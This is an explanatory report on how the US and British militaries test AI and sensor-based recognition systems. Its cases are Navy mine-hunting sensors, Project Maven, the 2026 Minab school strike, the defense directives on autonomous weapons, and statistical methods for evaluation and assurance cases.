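The Navy ran operational tests of the current AQS-20C, towed by an unmanned boat, from shore and from an LCS in August and September 2022. Some of the tests departed from the plan that DOT&E had approved, so the Navy had to do more testing. DOT&E also told the Navy to fix the software failures it had seen and test again in realistic conditions. The Navy declared the sonar ready for initial use in spring 2023 and approved full-rate production that year. DOT&E planned to assess the sonar's effectiveness in a classified report, so there is no public detection rate to compare with the AQS-20A's record.

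### COBRA on one beach

The Navy divided COBRA's requirements into stages. Block I only had to find unburied mines and obstacles on a beach in daylight. Block II was to add night operations and the surf zone, and Block III was to add detection of buried mines. This is reasonable engineering, but it meant Block I could pass without detecting many of the mines a landing force might meet.

In early developmental tests, COBRA had a low probability of detecting small mines and mines in some surroundings. The Navy's program office attributed this to vegetation, because the camera can't see mines covered by grass. The Navy then lost an operational assessment when a rocket exploded after liftoff and damaged both drones meant to carry COBRA. By 2014 the program had postponed its date for initial use five times, by a total of 115 months, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Acquisition of the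 Navy's Mine Countermeasures Mission Package* (2018).

Sailors finally tested COBRA in May 2017 at Wallops Island, Virginia. The drone flew 21 missions over mine lines, minefields and obstacles on sand with and without plants. COBRA missed the requirement for one class of targets, but DOT&E still judged it better than any existing way to survey a beach. The test did not include very small mines, so it could not show whether COBRA still had trouble with small targets.

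Twenty-one flights are also too few to establish a low miss rate. If a sensor found a given minefield on all 21, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its miss rate would still be 13 percent, and that assumes repeated flights over one beach are independent trials.

The Navy declared COBRA ready for initial use that July, after the first of five planned test periods. It completed a second aboard the USS Coronado in April 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Coronado Completes Operational Testing of New Mine Detection System* (2018). It later planned to seek bids for Block II, but in fiscal 2024 it removed Block I from the standard LCS mine-hunting package, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for that year.

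### Familiar water and dummy mines

The same problem arose in a related program, Knifefish, an unmanned underwater vehicle with software that helped classify objects after each mission. Inside Defense reported that DOT&E criticized the Navy for testing it in areas and environments similar to those where its developers had trained and tuned the classification algorithm. In MSTAR's terms, such testing measures accuracy but gives little evidence of robustness. The Navy dropped Knifefish and COBRA from the package in the same year.

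The neutralizer tests were selective in a similar way. In 2014, crews used AMNS against dummy mines only where currents were weak. In the 2015 evaluation, they launched 107 inert neutralizers at 66 targets and succeeded more often than before. DOT&E attributed the improvement mostly to better conditions and to the Navy's decision to avoid most seabed targets, which had caused the most failures earlier.

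Using inert mines limits tests of sensors less than tests of neutralizers. A sonar or laser responds to a mine's shape and surface, so a good replica without explosives can serve as a fair target, though it may look different from a mine covered in marine growth after months in the sea. With neutralizers, testers can't tell from an inert target whether the charge would have destroyed a real mine. Tests with inert mines also don't put crews under the pressure of working near live ones.

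### Fielding before the final test

The requirements documents for ALMDS and AMNS required both systems to complete initial operational testing before the Navy declared them ready for use. The Navy declared both ready in November 2016 without completing that testing. In 2018, the DoD Inspector General objected and recommended that the Navy stop buying ALMDS, AMNS and COBRA, the three systems the Inspector General had reviewed, until operational tests showed that they worked. The Inspector General also reported DOT&E's charge that the Navy's results from 2015 were incorrect because the Navy had left out some of the test data.

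The Navy replied that the systems had met or exceeded their primary requirements in 2015 and 2017. It was due to retire its old minesweepers and helicopters, and officials argued that giving the new equipment to training squadrons was the best way to find and fix faults. Those squadrons had reported no problems.

The Navy had a point about urgency, and use by ordinary crews can reveal breakdowns, awkward procedures and false contacts, but it is a poor way to measure how many mines a sensor misses. When a crew searches real waters and finds nothing, nobody knows whether it missed any mines. Measuring the miss rate requires mines in positions known to the testers but not the crew. In 2016 the Navy did plan to use fleet exercises to measure how ALMDS's detection rate varied with water depth and the spacing between mines.

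Nine years later, the Navy had supplied some fleet data on ALMDS and AMNS but still not enough to determine whether the LCS package was effective, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal 2025. The Navy also told DOT&E that it did not intend to carry out the missing performance evaluation. The Secretary of the Navy had nevertheless certified in June 2025 that the package, together with other mine-clearing units, met the requirements for the Middle East.

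Three LCSs then replaced the four wooden-hulled Avenger minesweepers based in Bahrain. In Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), retired captains and analysts said the new ships were less effective than the old ones. Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026), published nine days later, quoted the chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, calling the equipment "a very good package."

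## The Air Force missile detector and Project Maven: neural networks away from their training data

A mine-hunting crew can see that the water is murky, but a neural network may give no sign that its images no longer resemble its training data. It can also assign high confidence to wrong answers. Shaya's radar experiments measured only accuracy. In 2021 an Air Force general described a test that also covered confidence.

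### One missile from the side, several from above

The news article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, on an experimental program for recognizing surface-to-surface missiles. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight overhead. Simpson put the program's accuracy on the new data at about 25 percent, although its own confidence was 90 percent.

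The 90 percent was the program's estimate of how often it was right, not a measured success rate. The article reports only that the program performed well under the original conditions, so the size of the fall in accuracy to 25 percent is unknown.

The program was badly calibrated on the new images. Suppose it made 100 reports, each with a confidence of 90 percent. An analyst who believed that figure would expect 10 mistakes and get 75. If the confidence had been 25 percent, the analyst would at least have known to check every report.

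Bad confidence figures also cause errors in any software that uses them. Suppose a missile and a harmless object are initially equally likely, and a second, independent sensor gives odds of 3 to 1 against a missile. Software that uses the program's 90 percent figure multiplies 9 to 1 by 1 to 3, which gives odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a missile, or 75 percent. If only a quarter of the program's reports are right, the correct calculation is 1 to 3 times 1 to 3, which gives 1 to 9, or 10 percent. The common safeguard of sending low-confidence reports to a person would also fail, because a report at 90 percent would be above a cutoff of, for example, 80 percent and would not be sent for review.

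All of this rests on an officer's spoken remarks, not a published test. The article doesn't give the number of images, define a correct answer, or specify whether 90 percent was an average or a typical score. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the poor performance can't be attributed to any one of them.

The change seems to have been larger than the subtle tweak the article describes. In MSTAR's terms it was an extended operating condition, and a severe one, since Shaya's networks lost most of their accuracy when the angle alone changed by 45 degrees.

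Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told the same outlet that this kind of brittleness comes from training data with too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. Armed forces often have such data. They may hold many overhead images but few from other angles, and they can't photograph Chinese or Russian missiles at will, the way a car company can photograph pedestrians.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The training data explthe low accuracy better than they explain the high confidence. More varied data would have helped with this view, but the network could make the same confident errors on the next unfamiliar one. Comparing the known sensor and viewing angle with the training records, as one could for a radar library with gaps, could have flagged this case regardless of the network's confidence.

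### Project Maven's first deployment

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan led the project, which later took on satellite images too.

Maven's networks learned from video frames in which people had drawn a box around each object and chosen a class for it. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran the daily work, said in July 2017 that the Pentagon's list had 38 classes. The military's own workforce did much of the labeling, using a data-labeling company's services. Gregory Allen, a defense researcher, wrote in December 2017 that the team had labeled more than 150,000 images for its first training sets and expected to reach a million by the end of January.

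Maven's labels were less reliable than MSTAR's because the labelers had to judge from the video what each object was. If labelers get one object in ten wrong, a detector that makes no mistakes will score only 90 percent, and one that has learned the labelers' mistakes will score higher.

Analysts in the Middle East received the first software in December 2017, about eight months after the project began, and used it on video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. Marcus Weisgerber reported in Defense One that the software correctly identified objects such as people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time in the first days, and about 80 percent a little over a week and a handful of updates later.

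That is a quick improvement, and it supports the project's main strategy of fielding an imperfect detector early and fixing it on real data. How much the detector improved is harder to tell, because "correct 60 percent of the time" can mean several things. If it means the share of reports that were right, the detector could have reached 80 percent without finding any more objects. Suppose 100 objects are present and the detector makes 100 reports, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. An update that removes 25 of the false reports leaves 60 right out of 75, or 80 percent, but the detector still misses 40 of the objects.

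The updates came during work at one site, so some of the gain may also have come from learning the local roads, roofs and light, a shortcut like learning the grass in MSTAR. Testing the updated version over a different town, without retraining it, would have shown how much of the gain depended on the site.

### Tanks, analysts and snow

A better-known comparison dates from February 2024, when Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a heavy user of Maven. These are the main public accuracy figures for Maven:

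| Published | Task | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | People, cars and buildings in drone video | First days at a site in the Middle East | About 60% |
| December 2017 | The same | Just over a week later, after several updates | About 80% |
| February 2024 | Identifying a tank | Human analysts | 84% |
| February 2024 | Identifying a tank | Maven | About 60% |
| February 2024 | Identifying a tank | Maven, in snow | Below 30% |

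The two 60 percent figures come from different tasks, sensors and places, and the later software covered many more kinds of data, so the figures don't show that Maven failed to improve over six years. None of the figures comes with a false-alarm rate.

Snow covers edges and markings and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. It would make the task harder for people too, but there is no comparable figure for analysts in snow, so the 24-point gap in ordinary conditions could be wider or narrower there.

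Maven's utility, in MSTAR's sense, depends on the season. Its accuracy would average about 57 percent if a tenth of a unit's images showed snow and 45 percent if half did. A unit deploying in January could not tell from an annual average how much snow would lower the system's accuracy.

The case for using a detector that is less accurate than an analyst is speed. In Manson's account, an officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The extra speed is useful if the officer can recognize a bad report in 45 seconds, but its value is much more doubtful if the officer needs another source to do so, such as a recent image or a call to someone who knows the area.

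### What retraining fixes

Retraining can solve a problem like snow. The developers collect and label snowy images, add them to the training data and issue a new version of the model. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which advised the Department of the Air Force (DAF), considers it certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data. It concludes that armed forces can't safely use such models without a continuing cycle of monitoring, retraining and testing.

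Besides a faster way to install software, the retraining cycle needs an aircraft that records what its sensor saw and what the model reported. Someone then has to notice that performance has dropped, get the recordings to a place with enough computing power, and label them correctly. Commercial systems are often designed for a fast, permanent connection, which a forward base in wartime may not have. The committee expected that some units would have to retrain and test models on local computers and send the changes back later. It judged that the Air Force was not prepared for this pace of updates.

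Collecting the right examples for retraining is difficult. Some makers of self-driving cars find mistakes efficiently by saving the moments when the software and the human driver disagree. An analyst who checks only a detector's reports can correct its false alarms but doesn't see the trucks it missed. Retraining on these corrections will reduce false alarms but may not reduce misses. To find the misses, someone has to search a random sample of the video without the detector's help.

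An enemy can also influence what the detector learns. Simpson saw a risk of spoofed data, and if labelers mistake decoys for real vehicles, retraining could let those decoys shape the next version. A detector that is never retrained is also vulnerable, because the enemy can study it and find out what it misses.

### The evidence a new version lacks

Retraining a network on snowy scenes changes weights that it also uses in deserts, so a version that improves in one place can get worse in another. The National Academies committee therefore wanted evaluators to test each new model under both the old conditions and the new ones.

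Testing both versions on the same stored images makes this fairly cheap. Suppose evaluators keep 1,000 independent desert images and get these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 180 |

On the same 1,000 images, the old version scores 80 percent and the new one 77. Only one version is correct on 70 of those images, the old one on 50 and the new one on 20. If the versions were equally good, each would be expected to win about 35 of the 70, and the old version's count would usually fall between 27 and 43. The decline is therefore almost certainly real. If evaluators had tested the versions on two separate sets of 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 3.6 points, and they could easily have dismissed the three-point loss as chance.

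Stored images can also carry some of the old version's test record over to the new one. The new version can fail where the old one would have succeeded only if their answers differ, so

$$P(\text{new version fails})\le P(\text{old version fails})+P(\text{answers differ})$$

If the two versions give the same answer on 3,000 independent images from the desert, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on their rate of disagreement there. The new version's failure rate in the desert can then be at most about 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's. This check doesn't need labels, and drones produce many unlabeled images.

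It works only for conditions in which the new version was supposed to behave like the old one. Retraining was meant to change the answers in snow, so evaluators need new labeled images of snow that the developers did not train on. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent in snow again takes about 300 trials without a failure. If developers change the model's behavior in snow six times, the same standard requires about 1,800 trials, which would count as independent only if they came from new storms and new places.

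Even a complete set of stored images covers only conditions that have already been recorded. A detector that passes on desert, forest and snow may still fail in smoke. Like any withheld data, the stored images also become a weaker test with repeated use. Retraining therefore keeps a detector up to date with conditions it has recently met, but gives much less reason to trust it in new ones.

### Who tests the updates

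Shanahan, a retired general who later became the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes the difficulty in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The services used to upgrade large software systems every couple of years and could run developmental and operational tests on each upgrade. Shanahan expects AI systems to be updated within "hours and days", especially in a war, because a model that isn't updated will go stale.

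Shanahan thought no central test center could keep up with that, so units might need their own qualified testers, perhaps with a patch like the one that graduates of elite weapons schools wear. Testing would then happen close to the conditions that matter, but the people who need an update for tomorrow's mission would also decide whether it is good enough. Independent evaluation exists to avoid that kind of conflict. A unit could run the comparison on stored images in an afternoon and leave the harder judgments to an outside evaluator, but somebody would first have to build and maintain the image collection.

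Maven lacked such arrangements. The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing and sustaining AI. It cited Maven as an example of AI that the military had added to a major program after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process. The program was the Distributed Common Ground System, the Air Force's network for analyzing intelligence. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this [type of] T&E" (test and evaluation).

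Maven probably reached analysts in eight months because it bypassed the normal process, and suggesting objects to trained analysts is a fairly safe first use for a detector. But under the normal process, an independent tester would have measured how the software affected the whole job, including the people doing it.

At the same event as Shanahan, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security gave an example of a problem that image tests can't reveal. A dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had beaten a human pilot in simulation. When engineers put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots switched it off because of the same novel maneuvers that had impressed the engineers. An updated detector could have a similar problem if, for example, it suddenly reported far more objects than its analysts were used to checking.

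### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

By 2026, "Maven" usually meant the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that does much more than detect objects. In the US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* attributes this description to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who added that the system identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to strike it, including the choice of weapon. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude.

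Central Command used the system on a new scale. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that it used the system to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They warn that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI faster than its capacity to evaluate it. Target counts don't show how many of the targets matched their descriptions in the database.

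A system like this can fail even when every detector in it works. A detector identifies what is in an image, but compiling a target list also requires knowing who uses a building now, and that information may come from a database entry that is years old.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports of the death toll varied. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, which matches the local prosecutor's final count.

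President Trump at first blamed Iran. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Intercept (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) published similar accounts the same day. All three relied on unnamed officials and may have shared some sources.

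Satellite images support the claim that the record was out of date. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation whose sources included officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a December 2025 image of the school still walled off, with people standing in front of it.

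At least one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and the notes never reached the people who planned the strike. So at least some of the available images showed the change clearly enough for a person to recognize it. None of these accounts describes a neural network mistaking a picture of the school for one of a military building.

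Several accounts describe decisions to skip checks. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in alerts about the need to do so. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack had left less time for confirmation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

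Accounts of Maven's role differ. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the initial speculation about AI had been wrong. In September, Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on Maven as one of three main failures, along with bad intelligence and old satellite images. The site was already cataloged as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output included it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users had expected the software to flag outdated records or contradictions, though the officials were unsure why those users did.

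Both accounts can be right. The software may have processed a false record as designed, while the people using it checked less than they would have without it. The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If the target-development software did display warnings about old intelligence, some users had good reason to expect them, and overriding them was the worse failure. The public reports don't establish whether the people who relied on Maven's recommendation could see those warnings.

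Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That is a fair description of a tool that ranks the records it receives. The defense is weaker if the tool's speed was the reason nobody rechecked the records, but the available evidence doesn't show whether it was.

The official findings could, but O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had not published them as of November 26. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation's report in April, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, and Central Command then held on to it. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from Crust News, an outlet hostile to the administration, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not publish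 before the November 3 elections.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Because the mission's finding concerns the duty to verify, it would apply whether the unverified recommendation came from software or a person.

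A congressional hearing that month did not establish what caused the strike. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. Witnesses made a policy argument, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

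Retraining Maven's detectors would not have corrected the database entry, but evaluators can test a target list by comparing a random sample of its records with recent images and other sources. If they checked 300 records and found no errors, they could put the error rate below 1 percent by the rule of three. At that rate, a list of 1,000 targets could still include as many as 10 wrong sites, and a list of 13,000 could include 130. Even after a clean sample, it would not have been safe to skip the check on each target.

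After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule a target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but as with the Navy's mine-hunting sensors, counting what a system finds doesn't measure how much it misses. To measure that, evaluators would have to mix records known to be wrong into a realistic target list, then count how many the software flags and how many of those its users remove.

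## What US and British test rules now require of military AI

American and British rules require armed forces to test recognition software, and they specify who must approve the results. They set no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, so each program sets its own pass mark. A program with a weak requirement can follow every rule and still field a poor recognizer. The Navy ran this risk with its mine-hunting sonar, whose early requirements put no limit on false classifications.

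### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is binding and replaced a 2012 version. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if a person monitors it and can stop it. A weapon whose recognition software points out targets for a gunner to choose from is semi-autonomous.

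All these weapons must go through realistic developmental and operational tests. They must work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and stay within the time and area the commander intended. Changes made after operational testing require further tests, including a regression test, which checks that new software has not damaged safety features that worked before.

The military services must produce this evidence. An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. At the second review, the undersecretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Legislative text collected by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, would require the secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and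 explain it.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do operator-supervised defenses that protect staffed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot appears to fit this exemption even in automatic mode. The directive's testing requirements would still apply, but the three officials would not have to examine whether the tests had included enough friendly aircraft.

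Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the line between the groups can also be hard to draw. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. Suppose a brigade launches drones at such a formation 20 minutes after a scout aircraft saw it, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets. The search also changes the task for testers, because the drones need to recognize tanks across the district, not just in one known place, and keep a low false-alarm rate over everything else there.

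### Operational testing and the power to stop a program

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedures for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing examines the damage that weapons do and how well vehicles survive hits. DOT&E issued the manual on December 9, 2024, together with its parent policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it.

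Each service's own operational testers run the trials. For major programs, federal law bars the contractor's employees from taking part in these tests, except in jobs they would also do once the system is in service. DOT&E has to approve the test plan, and the program can't enter full-rate production until DOT&E has reported on the results to Congress.

However, the official in charge of the purchase can go ahead with production despite a critical report, and the law allows limited production before the test is complete. DOT&E's influence comes mostly from its control over test plans and from the embarrassment a bad report can cause. The Navy declared its mine-hunting laser ready in 2016 without finishing the operational test.

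The newest guidance on developmental testing is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It advises independent government test teams and, secondarily, industry. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it covers a drone that finds and follows trucks by itself but not software that marks trucks on an analyst's screen. Maven's detectors would fall outside it. An earlier companion, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends testing whether people trust a system about as much as its performance justifies, which matters most for such decision aids.

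### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence published Part 1 of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. Part 1 of a JSP usually gives mandatory direction, and Part 2 gives guidance. JSP 936 applies to AI from planning to disposal and is not limited to weapons.

JSP 936 requires the project team to show that its system is dependable, with evidence from suppliers where necessary. Each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, and projects with greater ethical risk need approval at a higher level. These rules cover recognition software on an analyst's screen, which the US directive's senior review does not. But Britain has no counterpart to DOT&E, the US test office that must by law report to Congress.

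| Document | Binding? | Who produces the evidence | Who can stop fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Military services | Any of three senior officials, for autonomous weapons without an exemption or waiver |
| Manual 5000.101 | Yes | Service operational testers | The official who decides on the purchase, after DOT&E's report |
| 2025 guidebook | No | Government test teams and contractors | Nobody, since it assigns no authority |
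| JSP 936, Part 1 | Yes | Project team and suppliers | Approving officials, more senior for higher risk |

### The order to revise the US rules

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No revised directive seems to have been published since, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

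The memorandum requires testing as well as speed. It gave agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI and called for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. It also requires contracts or other measures to keep companies from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps testers because an unannounced update can make their results obsolete.

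The memorandum's definition of robustness is close to the one MSTAR's evaluators used. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testing a system only within its intended conditions therefore wouldn't show that it meets the definition, though the memorandum doesn't specify how far outside them testers should go.

### Breaking a mission into testable parts

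The Department of Defense guidebook recommends dividing a mission into tasks, testing each one, then testing them together in repeated rounds. For example, a drone might have to find military trucks along a road and follow them. Its software would search the video, classify what it finds, select a vehicle and steer toward it. If the drone followed the wrong truck, testers would need to know which of these steps failed.

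For a mission with steps $A$, $B$ and $C$, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success})=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A,B)$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the chance that $B$ succeeds when it receives the output of a successful $A$. A test of one part by itself often measures something else. Suppose the drone finds 90 percent of trucks, and its classifier names 95 percent of them correctly in chips that an engineer has cut out by hand. Multiplying gives 86 percent. But if the drone's own chips are off center and the classifier gets only 80 percent of those right, the drone finds and correctly names 72 percent. The SAMPLE experiments with shifted chips suggest that this kind of loss can be large.

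Testers also need requirements they can test. The guidebook lists common difficulties, including requirements that are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or subjective. "The drone shall identify hostile trucks reliably" is too broad and subjective. A testable version would specify the types of truck, the terrain, the lighting, the range, the detection rate and the number of false reports allowed per hour.

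### Choosing trials and mixing in simulated ones

The guidebook also recommends using statistical test design to decide which combinations of conditions to fly and how many trials each needs. Factorial designs are one tool for choosing the combinations. Suppose the drone finds 90 percent of trucks in the open, and the testers want to know whether camouflage nets lower that rate. If nets lower it to 80 percent, about 200 independent trials in each condition give the testers an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. They need nearly 700 in each condition to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 85 percent.

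Flying all those trials is expensive, so the guidebook recommends combining live, virtual and constructive tests. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive test the people are simulated too.

One way to combine them is to run a large number of simulated trials, repeat a few of them live, and use the differences to correct the simulator's average. If $\bar{s}$ is the detection rate over all the simulated trials, the corrected estimate is

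$$\hat{p}=\bar{s}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-s_i)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the drone found the truck in live trial $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the simulated drone found it in the matching simulated trial. Otherwise they are 0. Suppose two simulators each give a detection rate of 90 percent over 10,000 trials, and the testers repeat 100 of those trials live:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
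| Found only in simulation | 3 | 6 |
| Found only in the live trial | 1 | 4 |
| Corrected detection rate | 88% | 88% |
| Margin of error | about 4 points | about 6 points |

Both simulators are too optimistic by two points on average, but only simulator A saves much flying, because it usually fails on the same trials as the real drone. Getting the same precision without it would take about 260 live flights. With simulator B, the margin of error is nearly the same as with the 100 live flights alone. A simulator that is right on average may therefore still be of little help, and testers can tell only by comparing simulated and live results trial by trial.

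### Watching a system after fielding

Under the Department of Defense guidebook, testing continues after a service has accepted a system. Suppose a detector normally gets 90 percent of scenes right, and a unit checks 50 randomly chosen scenes a month against reliable information about what was there. The unit raises an alarm if 10 or more are wrong. If accuracy stayed at 90 percent, a false alarm would occur about once every three and a half years. If accuracy dropped to 80 percent, the chance of an alarm would be 56 percent in the first month and 80 percent within two months.

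Two months may be acceptable for a border patrol but is far too long for a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets on its first day. In combat, the unit may also have no good information about what was in each scene. Monitoring then has to rely on signs that don't require that information, such as an unfamiliar viewing angle or a sudden jump in the number of reports.

Another method in the guidebook is runtime assurance, in which a simple program monitors a complex one and takes over or switches it off if it exceeds set limits. Engineers can test the simple program much more thoroughly than a neural network. It can enforce a map boundary or a minimum altitude, but it can't check whether the network has mistaken a school bus for a truck.

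### An assurance case for an invented vehicle detector

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. British military safety rules have long required a similar document, the safety case, and the Department of Defense guidebook recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems.

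Suppose an army wants to use a detector to help analysts find military vehicles in drone video. The main claim is that the detector is good enough for this job over open desert in daylight. All the results below are invented:

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It finds at least 90 percent of the vehicles. | The evaluators used vehicles and sites that the developers had never seen. | It found vehicles in 564 of 600 images. |
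| It reacts to the vehicles and not to the places where they park. | A detector that reacted to the places would keep reporting after the vehicles had left. | It made 3 reports in 600 images of the same places, empty. |
| Analysts reject most of its false reports. | The trial used ordinary analysts, and real vehicles were as rare as on a mission. | Twenty analysts rejected 270 of 300 false reports. |
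| Nobody can use it at night or outside the desert by mistake. | A separate program checks the clock and the map and switches the detector off. | It switched off in all 300 attempts. |

The first claim is the weakest, although its evidence looks strong. The detector found 94 percent of the vehicles, and if the 600 images were independent trials, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval would be 92 percent. But the trials would not be independent if the images showed only 12 vehicles, 50 times each, because a detector that has trouble with one vehicle will probably miss it repeatedly.

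Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $m$ is the number of images per vehicle, and $r$ is the correlation between results on images of the same vehicle. With $r=0.2$, the 600 images provide about as much information as 56 independent images. The lower end of the interval falls to about 88 percent, so the evidence no longer supports the claim of 90 percent.

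The evaluators could fix this without taking more images. If they took 10 images of each of 60 vehicles, the 600 images would give about as much information as 214 independent images, and a score of 94 percent would put the lower end of the confidence interval just under 91 percent. Borrowing 60 vehicles would cost more than borrowing 12.

The main claim depends on all four smaller claims being true. If the evaluators are 95 percent sure of each, they can be only 80 percent sure that all four are true, unless they know more about how the possible errors are related. The case also leaves out camouflage and decoys. The army would have to exclude them from the main claim, though it can't easily stop an enemy from using them, or add a fifth claim that covers them and test it.

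An assurance case can become paperwork that supports what its writers already believe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. A good check is to have someone outside the program look for the weakest part of the case's argument, with access to the raw test data.

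### Who has the people and tools to do this

Several assessments have cast doubt on whether the Pentagon can test AI on the scale its rules imply. The National Academies committee recommended in 2023 that the Air Force put a general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, still thought in 2026 that the Pentagon was not well prepared for such testing.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more specific about what is missing. Testers may not know that a system contains AI, so the report recommends contracts that require companies to disclose where they have used it. It recommends shared, validated simulation tools, because separate programs otherwise build their own. It also recommends that officials turn principles such as "equitability" into quantities that testers can measure.

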